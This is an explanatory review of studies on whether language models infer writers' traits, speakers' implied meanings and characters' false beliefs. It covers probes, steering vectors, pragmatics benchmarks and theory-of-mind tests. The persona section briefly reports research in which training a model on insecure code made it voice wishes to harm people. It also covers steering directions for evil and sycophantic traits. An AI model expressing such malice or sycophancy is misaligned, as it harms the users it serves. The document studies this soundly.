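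Joshi and colleagues' experiments with a large model used Alpaca, which is instruction-tuned, so they cannot show what training on prediction alone produces. A probe on Alpaca's activity predicted whether its answer to a TruthfulQA question would be true before Alpaca began writing it. The probe's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that allows for one answer being more common, was about 65%. Joshi and colleagues concede that the probe may have picked up on the style of the question or a false assumption in it.

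They then trained Alpaca further on correct answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. Truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers lowered the figure to 10%, and training on ordinary question-answering data did not raise it. The test questions shared no facts with the training questions, so Joshi and colleagues conclude that the training had moved the model towards a truthful persona. A simpler explanation, which they mention in a footnote, is that many of the questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer, so a model could do better just by learning to reject the premise. On 83 misconceptions from another source, the same training raised truthfulness only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, though training on false answers still lowered it to 31%.

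The arithmetic networks show more clearly how such a choice might work. Just before a network answered, probes could recover the true result from its activity at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79% of the time, whichever kind of agent it was imitating, compared with less than half and about a quarter for the result of an unrelated operation. The network apparently works out what both kinds of agent would write, then picks one. In these experiments, though, every equation began with the agent's name, whereas a model reading ordinary text often has to infer who is writing.

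### Chess players of known strength

Chess databases list each player's Elo rating, which is calculated from past results. This gives researchers an independent record of the people who produced the text, which they lack for reviews and trivia. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a transformer with 50 million weights to predict the next character in 16 million game transcripts, without showing it the ratings.

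Karvonen trained a probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those above 2050, using the network's activity between turns 25 and 35. It was right 90.5% of the time. The same kind of probe on a network with random weights was right 69.3% of the time, which shows how much a probe can get from the transcript when the network is untrained. Most players in the data were rated between these two groups. The results were less impressive when the probe had to predict the rating itself, with an average error of 150 points, against 215 for the random network.

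He then averaged the network's activity over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players. He used the resulting "skill vector" to steer the network in games against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a chess program. Subtracting the vector cut the win rate from 69.6% to 11.9%. More than 98% of the network's moves were still legal, so it could still play. Adding the vector raised the win rate only to 72.3%. Karvonen suggests that there was little room for improvement, since the average player in the training data was already stronger than the network.

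The result was very different when each game began with 20 random moves. The unmodified network won only 16.7% of these games, and adding the skill vector raised this to 43.2%. A likely explanation is that random moves look like the work of bad players, so the network predicted more bad play. If it had already been playing as well as it could, adding a vector for high skill should not have helped. This is some of the most direct evidence that a network trained only on prediction estimates a hidden trait of the people behind a text and adjusts its output to match.

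However, skill is neither a belief nor an aim. Weak players want to win as much as strong ones do. The experiment also doesn't show whether the network represents a player's lasting ability or only the quality of the moves so far. Similarly, it is unclear whether the sentiment neuron tracks a reviewer's verdict or the tone of recent sentences.

### Personas in base models

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, extend the idea of modelling writers to AI assistants. In *The Persona Selection Model*, they propose that a model learns during pretraining to simulate many kinds of people and characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They credit the general idea to Andreas and others. In one of their examples, the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes a continuation in which a man gives a colleague a lukewarm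 reference because he secretly wants the same job. This example illustrates their claim but does not test it, and most of their other evidence comes from post-trained models.

Some of that evidence concerns aims. Researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. Marks and colleagues explain this as an inference about character, since someone who slips security holes into other people's code is more likely than most to be malicious. The wider misbehaviour disappears if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. Unlike the TruthfulQA introductions, this comparison changes the apparent aim while keeping the output the same. But a model trained on those prompts may have learned to behave badly only when asked, which would also explain the result, because the later conversations contain no such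 request.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) adds evidence about finished assistants. It links the default assistant persona to a single direction that appears to encode the types of character the assistant resembles. In its short summary of the *persona selection model*, Anthropic says it is less sure whether post-training also gives models goals of their own, and whether the model will still fit future systems that go through more post-training.

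Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, tested 17 base-model checkpoints of OLMo 3 for directions corresponding to four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. To find the direction for evil, they described a character called Alex who means to cause harm, and had the model continue a situation such as Alex finding a neighbour's wallet. They did the same for a harmless Alex. After another model filtered out incoherent or unsuitable continuations, they took the difference between the model's average activity for the two versions of Alex.

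Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, long before OLMo 3 received the instruction data in its mid-training. They may have existed even earlier, since the method doesn't work until a model can write coherently. The direction for humour developed much more slowly and had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Directions from early checkpoints also steered the post-trained model, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions (1 would mean they pointed the same way). Results were broadly similar in a second model family, Apertus, except that most of its early directions for evil had almost no effect after post-training.

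The effects were often modest. In a comparison of ways to find the direction for evil, steering raised the average score from under 2 to about 14 on a 100-point scale. Alex is also a character in the text, not its writer, and the description states what Alex wants, so the model does not have to infer it. These experiments show that base models acquire directions for character traits very early, but a model can portray a man as cruel without representing the aims of the person telling the story.

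## Do text predictors recover what a speaker means beyond the literal words?

People often leave their main point unsaid. If someone asks "Are you coming tonight?" and a friend replies "I have to work", the friend means no but has only mentioned work. Linguists call a meaning conveyed this way an implicature. The philosopher Paul Grice explained implicatures by supposing that speakers normally cooperate, which includes being truthful, relevant and as informative as necessary. A listener who assumes the reply is relevant will look for a reason the friend mentioned work, and the obvious one is that work rules out coming. A listener who recovers an implicature has therefore inferred something the speaker intended to communicate but did not state.

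Some implicatures depend heavily on context. "I have to work" would mean yes if the question were "Are you busy tonight?" But "Some students passed" nearly always suggests that not all did, because a speaker who knew all had passed would normally have said so. This is called a scalar implicature, in which the speaker's choice of a weaker word suggests that a stronger one would be false.

Researchers also test indirect requests, irony and deceit. In one story from *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022), a woman points at a full bag of garbage and asks her husband, "Are you going out?" In another, a father whose children are fighting in the back of the car says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here." In a third, a boy switches off the television and picks up a textbook just before his mother comes in, then tells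 her he has been reading. Unlike the woman, who wants her husband to work out what she means, the boy succeeds only if his mother doesn't work out his intention.

Writers rarely explain a hint, but they often describe what happened next. After "It's cold in here", a story may mention that someone closed the window. Hu and colleagues suggest that models could learn from such sequences what people want when they hint.

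### Seven kinds of non-literal language

Hu and colleagues tested models on deceit, indirect requests, irony, metaphor, humour, replies that break Grice's rules of conversation, and whether two sentences form a coherent story. Each task had 20 to 40 multiple-choice items, and for most tasks the wrong answers were of known types. In the garbage story, the correct answer is that the wife wants her husband to take the bag out, and the literal answer is that she wants to know his plans. The others are distractors loosely connected with the story, such as that she wants him to bring his friends over. A model that misses the hint but understands the sentence should choose the literal answer, while one that relies on loose associations should often choose a distractor.

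The three smallest of the seven models did no better than chance. The best ones, including text-davinci-002, beat chance on every task and came close to the 374 human participants on some. Humour, irony and broken conversational rules were the hardest. Text-davinci-002 chose the right punchline for only 55% of the jokes, compared with 20% by guessing. Hu and colleagues note that all three involve a speaker violating an expectation, and suggest that models may fail to represent some of the expectations people have. Like people, text-davinci-002 usually chose the literal answer when it was wrong.

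These results are weak evidence about what models learn from prediction alone, because six of the seven models had been tuned to follow instructions. The only base model, a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights, performed at chance, but a network that small may fail simply because it cannot use numbered answer options.

### Base and tuned models on yes-or-no replies

Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, compared types of training directly, using 600 exchanges in which the reply implies yes or no. They turned each exchange into two texts, one stating that the reply means yes and the other that it means no. In one exchange, Esther invites Juan to her party and he replies that he has to work, which means no. For most models, they counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right text a higher probability. Probabilities were unavailable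 for ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they scored the word the model produced. They averaged over six wordings of the texts, and also tried putting solved examples first.

| Training | Models | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction only | Six, from GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 51.3–61.0% | 57.7–68.7% |
| Tuned on dialogue | BlenderBot | 53.4% | 53.3% |
| Tuned with one instruction per dataset | T0, Flan-T5 | 55.6–60.8% | 47.0–61.7% |
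| Tuned with a separate instruction for each example | Six, including ChatGPT and GPT-4 | 60.2–81.8% | 73.9–82.0% |

Guessing would score 50%, and people averaged 86.2%. The best base model, GPT-3 given five examples, scored 17.5 points lower than people. GPT-4 reached 86.5% when it wrote out its reasoning first.

The gap between the first and last rows may not be due to tuning alone, since OpenAI had not published how it trained its models. Two models from the company Cohere allow a fairer comparison, because one was made by tuning the other. Without examples, the base model scored 58.5% and the tuned model 60.2%. With five examples, they scored 65.1% and 75.4%. Giving the tuned model examples with random answers did not lower its accuracy, so the examples probably helped by showing the format. Once the format was clear, tuning raised accuracy by about ten points.

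This is the main evidence that prediction alone captures only part of what speakers imply. But the best base model in the comparison, GPT-3, dates from 2020, and newer base models score much higher. When Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) repeated the test without examples in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, the OLMo 2 base models scored 71.7% with seven billion weights and 75.5% with 32 billion. Even a Qwen3 base model with 0.6 billion weights scored 63.8%, higher than any base model scored without examples in the original study. Ruis and colleagues had extrapolated that a model like GPT-3 would need about 642 billion weights to match people, but evidently better training data can partly make up for smaller size.

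Some of the improvement may have other causes, such as the instruction data in OLMo 2's mid-training. The test has also been public for years, so newer models may have been trained on its answers.

### What each stage of tuning adds

Yu and colleagues also built a harder test from pairs of replies with similar literal content. For example, when asked "Are you going to the gym?", one coworker admits to having slacked off lately, and another says, "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model has to explain what each speaker intends and why someone might prefer that reply. GPT-4.1 then compares the explanation with a reference that people have checked.

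Base models with seven or eight billion weights scored about 6 out of 10. Preference-tuned models, which are trained on pairs of replies with one marked as better, generally scored 8 or more. In direct comparisons for the smallest OLMo 2 model, the version with supervised instruction tuning beat the base model 73% of the time, and the preference-tuned version beat the supervised one 80% of the time. At 32 billion weights, though, the base model beat the supervised version 57% of the time but lost to the preference-tuned version 86% of the time.

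The test probably overestimates how much tuning improves a model's understanding of intent. Tuning teaches models to write clear, complete explanations, and a judge will prefer those even if both models understood the speaker equally well. GPT-4.1's ratings agreed well with human ratings, but people may have the same preference.

In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by comparing the probabilities that models assigned to fixed answers at each training stage. Every model was given the same four examples first and wrote no reasoning. The table shows accuracy on the exchanges from Ruis and colleagues, and how often each model took "some" to mean "not all". The models in both families have seven billion weights.

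| Stage | OLMo 3: indirect replies | OLMo 3: "some" as "not all" | OLMo 2: indirect replies | OLMo 2: "some" as "not all" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 67.0% | 75.6% | 69.8% | 43.6% |
| Supervised tuning | 76.8% | 39.7% | 73.3% | 42.3% |
| Preference tuning | 75.1% | 53.8% | 70.5% | 37.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 74.7% | 32.1% | 70.5% | 24.4% |

Tuning added about eight points to OLMo 3's score on indirect replies and almost nothing to OLMo 2's, much less than the 2022 comparison suggested. It also made both models read "some" more literally. For OLMo 3, most of this shift came during the supervised tuning that taught it to reason at length. Kou and colleagues found no decline in the pragmatic reading in versions trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

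Reading "some" literally is not a mistake in the way that misunderstanding "I have to work" is, because "some students passed" is still logically true if all of them passed. The pragmatic answer to these questions was also "yes", so a model that became less inclined to say yes would look more literal. The direction of change depends on the training. A Qwen model trained on another model's reasoning went from 41% to 86%.

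Longer reasoning tends to have a similar effect in finished models. It significantly reduced pragmatic readings of "some", "or", or both in 30 of 40 open models. GPT-5's pragmatic readings of "some" fell by 20.6 percentage points from its lowest effort setting to its highest. The results for Claude models depended on how the researchers asked the question.

Larger base models may have less to gain from tuning. *PUB* (2024), a collection of pragmatics tests, showed that instruction tuning helped small models most, while large models performed similarly with or without it. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) compared 48 models on pragmatics and social reasoning and found that tuning helped less than moving up a size class. The two abilities may share some units inside the networks.

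Recent tuned models come close to people on the older tests. Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *PragReST* that Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, scored 81.7% on the materials from Hu and colleagues, where people scored 86.4%, and 82.7% on the yes-or-no test. Training it to consider what a speaker would have said if they had meant something else raised the scores to 85.8% and 86.5%. The gap between models and people is wider on newer tests. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the best model on conversational implicatures written for the test, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 81%, while people scored 91%. On naturally occurring implicatures, the best model scored 60% and people scored 78%.

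### Inferring intent or learning what usually follows?

A model could pass many of these tests without inferring anything about the speaker. People often turn down invitations by saying they have to work, so a model could learn that this reply usually goes with "no". Ruis and colleagues looked for individual words that gave away the answers and found none, but that does not rule out learned links between whole questions and replies.

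*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* included a control that removed what the speaker said. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B still got every scalar item right, so their perfect scores are not evidence that they inferred a speaker's intention. They may have assigned a high probability to answers such as "not all the students passed" even without the speaker's words. Models also had a moderately strong tendency to guess correctly on the conversational items written for the test.

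Hu and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the speaker's words but removing the story. The models' accuracy fell most for irony, followed by deceit and broken conversational rules, and people's accuracy fell in a similar pattern. We would expect this if models used the situation to interpret the remark, since "it is so pleasant here" is ironic only when the place is plainly unpleasant. Accuracy fell less for indirect requests, perhaps because phrases like "I am getting cold" are conventional ways of asking for something.

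But models may get only a rough sense of the story. When Hu and colleagues shuffled its words, the best models still did reasonably well on most tasks, with metaphor the main exception. In one story, a boy breaks his mother's vase and blames the dog. The words "vase", "breaks" and "mother" may be enough to suggest that he is afraid of getting into trouble, even if the model cannot tell from the shuffled words who did what.

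Another control is to have the speaker cancel the implicature, as in "Some students passed. In fact, they all did." Kou and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on items with and without a cancellation. Without reasoning, the model recognised every scalar implicature but only 46% of cancellations, which looks more like a habit of reading "some" as "not all" than sensitivity to what the speaker means. With up to 512 tokens of reasoning, it recognised 90% of implicatures and 86% of cancellations. With no cap on reasoning, it recognised 94% of cancellations but only 65% of implicatures.

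The most direct control changes what the speaker knows. A teacher who says "Some students passed" after marking every exam implies that others failed. If she has marked only half of them, she may just be reporting what she has seen so far. The sentence is the same in both cases, so a fixed association between "some" and "not all" cannot explain a difference in how a model reads it. A panel of annotators judged 24 such scenarios and found "some" misleading in every scenario where the speaker had checked everything and acceptable in all the others.

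Most models that Kou and colleagues tested made little use of this difference. Qwen3-32B gave the pragmatic reading only 4.2 percentage points more often when the speaker had full knowledge, even with reasoning switched on. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the gap was much larger, at 84 points with low reasoning effort and 62.5 with high effort. This is good evidence that gpt-oss-120b takes account of what a speaker knows, but the model is post-trained, so its success could come from either prediction or later tuning.

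## Do models trained only on prediction pass false-belief tests?

False-belief stories suit this question because the experimenter decides what each character sees. But the highest early scores came from models that OpenAI had already tuned.

### The early dispute

*Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2022) tested three sizes of GPT-3, none of them tuned, on ToMi, a set of stories that a program assembles from a stock of characters, objects and containers. In one story, Noah and Nathan are in a garden with a banana in a basket. Nathan leaves, and Noah moves the banana to a suitcase. Some questions ask where the object is or was, and others ask where a character will look for it or where one character thinks another will look. Every question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

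When given a few solved examples, the largest model, davinci, answered 90% to 100% of the factual questions correctly but never more than 60% of the questions about beliefs. With four examples, it did best on true-belief stories, apparently because it tended to name the latest location, which is the right answer in those stories. Sap and colleagues suspected that the training text was part of the cause, because writers leave out what their readers already know and describe the main character's thoughts more often than anyone else's. They concluded that simply making models larger was probably not the best remedy.

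Four months later, Kosinski (2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. Research assistants who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 tasks. Half were modeled on the story of Maxi's chocolate, and half involved misleading labels. In one of these, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and cannot see inside it. Each task had two versions, with the locations or contents swapped, and to pass, a model had to answer three questions about each version correctly. Text-davinci-002 passed 70% of the tasks and text-davinci-003 passed 93%, compared with about 30% for text-davinci-001 and for Bloom, an open model of similar size. Kosinski suggested that models had gained the ability to attribute mental states as a by-product of better language skills.

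A model could have passed every task in the earlier version by assuming that characters are always wrong. After reviewers raised problems like this, Kosinski added three control stories to each task for the final version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024). In the popcorn task's control stories, Sam looks inside the bag, the label is accurate, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains. Counting the swapped versions, each task had eight stories and sixteen questions. Text-davinci-003 passed 20% of these tasks and GPT-4 passed 75%, while older models, including Bloom, passed none.

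The increase from six questions per task to sixteen accounts for little of the drop in text-davinci-003's score. If the model had made independent errors at the rate implied by its original 93%, it would still have passed about 82% of the longer tasks. Most of the drop must come from the control stories and other changes Kosinski made to remove unintended clues.

Trott and colleagues found in 2022 that text-davinci-002 rated the correct location as more likely in 74.5% of their passages, while people answered correctly 82.7% of the time. When models had to produce the missing word themselves, text-davinci-002 scored 73.4% and the original davinci scored 60.4%.

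The disagreement looks different once the models are sorted by training, using an appendix that Sap and colleagues added in March 2023.

| Model | Training | Results |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | Prediction only | 55–60% of belief questions (Sap); 60.4% of passages (Trott) |
| Bloom | Prediction only | About 30% of tasks, then none with the controls (Kosinski) |
| text-davinci-002 | Instruction tuning | 70% of tasks without the controls (Kosinski); 73.4% of passages (Trott) |
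| text-davinci-003 | Human feedback | 93% of tasks, then 20% with the controls (Kosinski) |
| GPT-4 | Post-training, details unpublished | 59% of belief questions (Sap); 75% of tasks with the controls (Kosinski) |

No base model in these studies did well. According to Trott and colleagues, OpenAI had tuned the models with "text" in their names on instructions. These include text-davinci-001, which Kosinski describes as the first edition of the largest GPT-3 model. He found that scores rose with each release, but this is little evidence about the effect of training on prediction alone, because the releases also differed in how OpenAI had tuned them.

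It is also unclear whether tuning was what helped. When Sap and colleagues tested the newer models without examples, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 beat davinci by 17 and 19 percentage points overall, but all of the improvement was on factual questions. GPT-4 did barely better than chance on ToMi's belief questions in the same year that it passed three quarters of Kosinski's tasks. This may be partly because ToMi's machine-made stories are stilted and some of its questions are about what one character thinks another believes. Later reports of adult-level performance are also based on tuned models. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) reports adult-level performance for GPT-4 and nearly adult-level performance for Google's Flan-PaLM.

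### Sixteen versions of one story

The passages Trott and colleagues wrote in 2022 have become a common test for base models. In one story, Ed gets home, puts his keys in the hall and leaves his bag in the study. Seana arrives and moves the keys to the study, either while Ed watches or without him seeing.

The wording varies which location is mentioned first and which is mentioned last. Ed either "puts his keys in the hall and leaves his bag in the study" or does these in reverse order, and Seana moves the keys either "from the hall to the study" or "to the study from the hall". With the two conditions and the explicit and implicit cues, there are sixteen versions of each story.

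With this balance, a model that always named the object's final location would get exactly half the passages right, and so would one that always named the first location mentioned, or the last. This mattered because text-davinci-002 did lean towards an object's original location when the story mentioned that location first. Balancing cannot rule out every shortcut, though. Researchers have to alter the stories to find out whether a model relies on stock phrases such as "while he was out".

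Suppose a model gives "hall" a probability of 0.30 and "study" 0.15 in the version where Ed misses the move. The log odds are log₂(0.30/0.15) = 1. The score is positive, so the model gives the original location the higher probability, which is correct. Suppose the model gives "hall" 0.24 and "study" 0.20 in the version where Ed watches. The log odds are log₂(0.24/0.20) ≈ 0.26. The model still gives "hall" the higher probability, which is wrong because Ed knows that the keys are in the study.

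The model got one of the two passages right, which is no better than guessing. But its log odds fell by 0.74 when Ed saw the move, so its predictions responded to what Ed knew, which researchers call sensitivity. A model with a strong enough preference for original locations could shift in the right direction on every pair of passages and still be only 50% accurate.

### Forty-one open models

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tests 41 models with published weights on the same passages. The models come from the Pythia, OLMo 2, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. Twenty were base models and 21 were instruction-tuned.

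To measure sensitivity, the researchers fitted a regression to each model's log odds on the 192 passages. The regression had terms for whether the character saw the move, the cue in the final sentence and the order of mention, and it let the effect of seeing the move vary from story to story. They removed the term for seeing the move and checked whether the fit became significantly worse, using a stricter threshold because they were running 41 tests. The fit became significantly worse for 14 models (34%), and the log odds of all 14 shifted in the right direction.

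The other 27 models may still be somewhat sensitive. With only twelve stories, an effect that is strong in some stories and absent in others can easily fall short of significance. When the researchers analysed all 41 models together, the average shift was significant and in the right direction.

Accuracy was mostly low, averaging 56.4%. The tuned models averaged 59.4%, which implies about 53% for the base models, barely above chance. That gap doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, because the Pythia models had no tuned versions to compare with. The base version of OLMo 2 with 13 billion weights and tuned versions of it all reached the best score, 74.5%. On these passages, that base model did as well as text-davinci-002 had in 2022, and about 14 points better than davinci, which has roughly thirteen times as many weights.

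In a regression that included model size, amount of training text, and instruction tuning, only size reliably predicted accuracy. Models with ten times as many weights scored about 8 percentage points higher on average. Together, the three properties explained 44% of the variation in accuracy between models.

Tests of larger models give little reason to expect that a model ten times the size of OLMo 2 13B would match people, as it would if the trend held. The researchers separately tested seven larger models, including Llama 3 with 70 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion. All seven, including three base models, were sensitive to what the character knew. But their accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 73.4%, so none beat the much smaller OLMo 2 13B. Within the main sample, the 32-billion-weight version of OLMo 2 also did worse than the 13-billion one.

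The researchers also checked whether asking tuned models to finish a sentence had put them at a disadvantage. Rephrasing the test as a question and answer, in each model's own chat format, raised their average from 59.4% to 62%, but the best models did not improve.

### Sensitivity, accuracy and competence

OLMo 2's released base models are not quite products of prediction on ordinary text, since their mid-training drew on instruction data. Kouwenhoven and colleagues ran the same 192 passages on copies from the end of the first training stage, before any of that. They report accuracy separately for the two kinds of final sentence. Averaging over both gives these figures:

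| Weights | False-belief passages | True-belief passages | All passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 27% | 76% | 52% |
| 7 billion | 30% | 84% | 57% |
| 13 billion | 74% | 54% | 64% |
| 32 billion | 91% | 55% | 73% |

The 32-billion-parameter model's 73% is the best evidence here that prediction alone can produce well-above-chance accuracy. The 13-billion-parameter model scored about ten points lower than its released base version in the 41-model study. Mid-training could explain the gap, although Kouwenhoven and colleagues found no clear difference in performance between its start and end. The two teams also calculated probabilities differently. Kouwenhoven and colleagues adjusted theirs so that a word such as "box" counted only as a complete word, not as the beginning of a longer one.

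The overall figures also combine very different scores on true-belief and false-belief passages. The 7-billion-parameter model usually named the object's real location whether or not the character knew about the move, so it did well on true-belief passages and badly on false-belief ones. The 32-billion-parameter model got nearly all the false-belief passages right but little more than half of the true-belief ones. It would have scored almost perfectly in a study that used only false-belief stories. The gap between a model's two scores also depends heavily on whether the final sentence contains the word "thinks".

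Comparing how often each model named the original location in the two conditions shows sensitivity more clearly. The 32-billion model named it in 91% of false-belief passages and 45% of true-belief ones, a difference of 46 points. The difference was 15 points for the 7-billion model and only 3 for the smallest. So the larger models responded more strongly to what the character had seen, even though they made more mistakes than the smaller ones in the true-belief condition.

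Competence is a stronger claim than sensitivity or accuracy. A person who can work out what others believe can do it whether a character learns of a change by telephone, is misled by a label, or guesses wrongly about somebody's plans. All 192 passages share one plot, in which someone moves an object, so even a perfect score would not show how far the ability extends. Replying to Kosinski in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) recommend testing simpler explanations, such as learned associations, and building a case from many different experiments, as researchers do with animals and young children. In *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024) assembled six experiments on beliefs, emotions and implied meaning, each with results from people for comparison.

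### Do the models account for people's answers?

The human score of 82.7% depends on which participants were excluded. In 2022, Trott and colleagues recruited 1,156 people online and had each complete one passage. They discarded nearly half, mostly for answering incorrectly when asked where the object really was at the start or end of the story. If they had discarded only the people who completed the passage with a word that was neither location, human accuracy would have been 73.1%, slightly below text-davinci-002's. The exclusions are defensible, because Trott and colleagues set the rule in advance and three quarters of the wrong answers to the checking questions named neither location, which suggests that people weren't paying attention. But with these exclusions, the comparison shows only that the best models do worse than attentive readers.

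Accuracy also doesn't show whether models and people respond to the same things. In both studies, the researchers tested whether a model's predictions could fully account for the effect of the character's knowledge on people's answers. They first used the cue, the order of mention and the model's log odds on the passage to predict whether a person would name the original or the final location. Then they added whether the character had seen the move. If the log odds already captured everything people took from this fact, adding it should not have improved the prediction.

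The added fact improved the prediction for all 41 models. The statistic that measures the improvement averages about 1 when the fact is useless, and here it ranged from 124 to 195. The larger models did little better, at 118 to 175.

One reason is that the effect is larger in people than in the models. People's accuracy of 82.7% means that they named the original location about 65 points more often when the character had missed the move than when the character had seen it. By the same calculation, the difference was 49 points for the best model and 13 for the average one. Another reason is that a model's log odds also reflect things that matter less to people, such as how common each word is, so even a model that tracked characters' knowledge fairly well could leave something for the added fact to explain. The log odds from a tuned version of OLMo 2 13B matched people's answers best, accounting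 for 26% of the variation across passages.

Trott and colleagues conclude that the statistics of language can produce some sensitivity to beliefs but, in the models tested so far, less than people have. People may also draw on social experience or innate abilities. A better predictor might still close the gap, though it would probably need far more language than people do. By the 2022 study's estimate, GPT-3 was trained on over 200 billion words, around 2,000 times as many as a ten-year-old has heard.

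### Could the models have read the test?

A model that had seen the passages and their answers during training, which researchers call contamination, could repeat the answers without working out what anyone believed. Sap and colleagues point out that OpenAI acknowledged finding part of BIG-Bench, a public collection of tests, in GPT-4's training data. BIG-Bench includes one of the two tests Sap and colleagues had used, but not the other, ToMi.

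Researchers usually write new stories so that the models won't have seen them in training. An assistant wrote Kosinski's original stories in August 2021, and the models he tested had training data from before September 2021. But this protection becomes less effective once the stories are published. Trott and colleagues wrote their passages for the 2022 study and put them online, and Jones and colleagues later included them in their collection. The Llama, Gemma and Qwen models in the 2026 study are more recent, and their developers released only the weights, so outsiders cannot search their full training data.

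They can search OLMo's. Kouwenhoven and colleagues did so for OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, using different methods for different parts of the data:

- **Web pages.** They looked up the known addresses of the test materials in the index of Common Crawl, the public web archive that supplies much of the training text. They found seven hits, but the archived copies did not include the passages, because the pages load their contents with a script that the crawler does not run.
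- **Collections of tests and instructions.** The 2021 version of FLAN, a large collection of this kind, is older than the passages. The 2022 version also appears in the post-training data, so they checked it there.
- **Post-training data.** They searched about 437,000 examples for OLMo 2 and 3 million for OLMo 3 for exact copies of the passages and questions, and found none.

They set aside mathematics, code, Wikipedia and academic papers as unlikely sources. Their conclusion that the passages are absent from the training data is somewhat stronger than the search supports. For the pretraining text, they checked known addresses instead of searching for the passages themselves, so they could have missed a copy elsewhere on the web. Academic papers are also a possible source, because the 2022 paper prints both the true-belief and false-belief versions of the story of Sean's book. That story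 would have little effect on the results, since a model that got all sixteen versions of it right and guessed on the rest would score about 54% instead of 50%.

Writing new stories also doesn't prevent a model from already knowing the plot. The web contains many accounts of Maxi's chocolate and its best-known successor, in which Anne moves Sally's marble, and most explain the right answer. A model could learn from these that a person who leaves the room in such a story will look in the old place, then apply the pattern to Ed and his keys. Kouwenhoven and colleagues acknowledge that their passages closely resemble the classic stories. They suggest training a model on text with all stories of this type removed, to separate a learned plot from a more general ability.

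## When does belief tracking appear in training, and what does later tuning add?

Checkpoints let researchers give the same test to one model at many points in its training. Rivière and colleagues did this with the 192 passages, using two model families whose developers publish checkpoints, OLMo 2 and Pythia. The Pythia models were trained on 299 billion tokens, and the OLMo 2 models on between 3.9 and 5 trillion in their first training stage, thirteen to seventeen times as many.

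### Neither size nor text is enough alone

The Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion weights, stayed at chance throughout training. The smallest OLMo 2 model, with 1 billion weights, also stayed at chance, although it was trained on 4 trillion tokens. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights improved, towards the end of the first stage of training. In a regression over all the checkpoints, extra weights likewise helped more when a model had been trained on more text.

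The two families also differ in their training data and design, so comparing them cannot show that the amount of text made the difference. Comparing checkpoints within OLMo 2 is a better test. An early checkpoint of the 13-billion-parameter model has the same design and size as the final one but was trained on less text, and it performs worse.

Pythia does not seem to be sensitive to what a character saw, though a model can have some sensitivity and still score at chance. Averaged over its checkpoints, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model named the original location in 34% of false-belief passages and 36% of true-belief ones, so it was no more likely to name that location when the character had missed the move. For the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the averages were 49% and 36%, a gap that appears even though many early checkpoints are included.

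Near the end of the first training stage, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's accuracy jumped on false-belief passages with an implicit cue, such as "Sean goes to get the book from the", but dropped on true-belief passages with an explicit cue. We would expect both changes if the model had become more likely to name the original location whatever the character saw. Part of the late rise may therefore reflect that tendency rather than better tracking of what the character knows.

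### Grammar first, then the facts of the story, then beliefs

Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared when belief tracking and grammar appear in training. They tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on a sample from BLiMP, a collection of tests covering 67 grammatical phenomena. The model passed 80% accuracy after training on about 2 billion tokens, or 0.05% of its total. It did not beat chance on the false-belief task until it had trained on nearly 500 billion tokens, or 12.5%.

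Grammar comes first by a wide margin on all of the paper's figures, but the size of the gap is uncertain because those figures are inconsistent. The percentages imply that belief tracking took 250 times as much text as grammar, while the main text gives a factor of about 25. According to the appendix, the model passed the grammar threshold within 25 billion tokens and needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on beliefs, which is a factor of 12.

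Grammar scores also stayed high once they had risen, while belief scores fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next. Accuracy on false-belief passages fell as training went on. Although this model scored above chance, it was right on only 57% of passages at the end of the stage.

The appendix's figure of 300 billion tokens is almost exactly the amount of text that Pythia models were trained on in total. If the Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights learned at a similar pace, its training ended about when the ability would have begun to appear.

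Tracking beliefs requires grammar, but more directly it requires knowing what happened in the story. A reader can't work out that Sean is mistaken about his book without knowing where it was and that someone moved it. Rivière and colleagues tested this knowledge by having the model complete 768 factual sentences. In half of them, the model has to fill in where the object was at the start or end of the story, and in the other half, which character put it in each place.

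The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model learned to complete the sentences about location before it learned to answer questions about beliefs, and it ended up more accurate on the location sentences. It also learned to name the person who moved the object. Because the sentences differed in wording, Rivière and colleagues tested the final checkpoint on more closely matched versions and found the same pattern.

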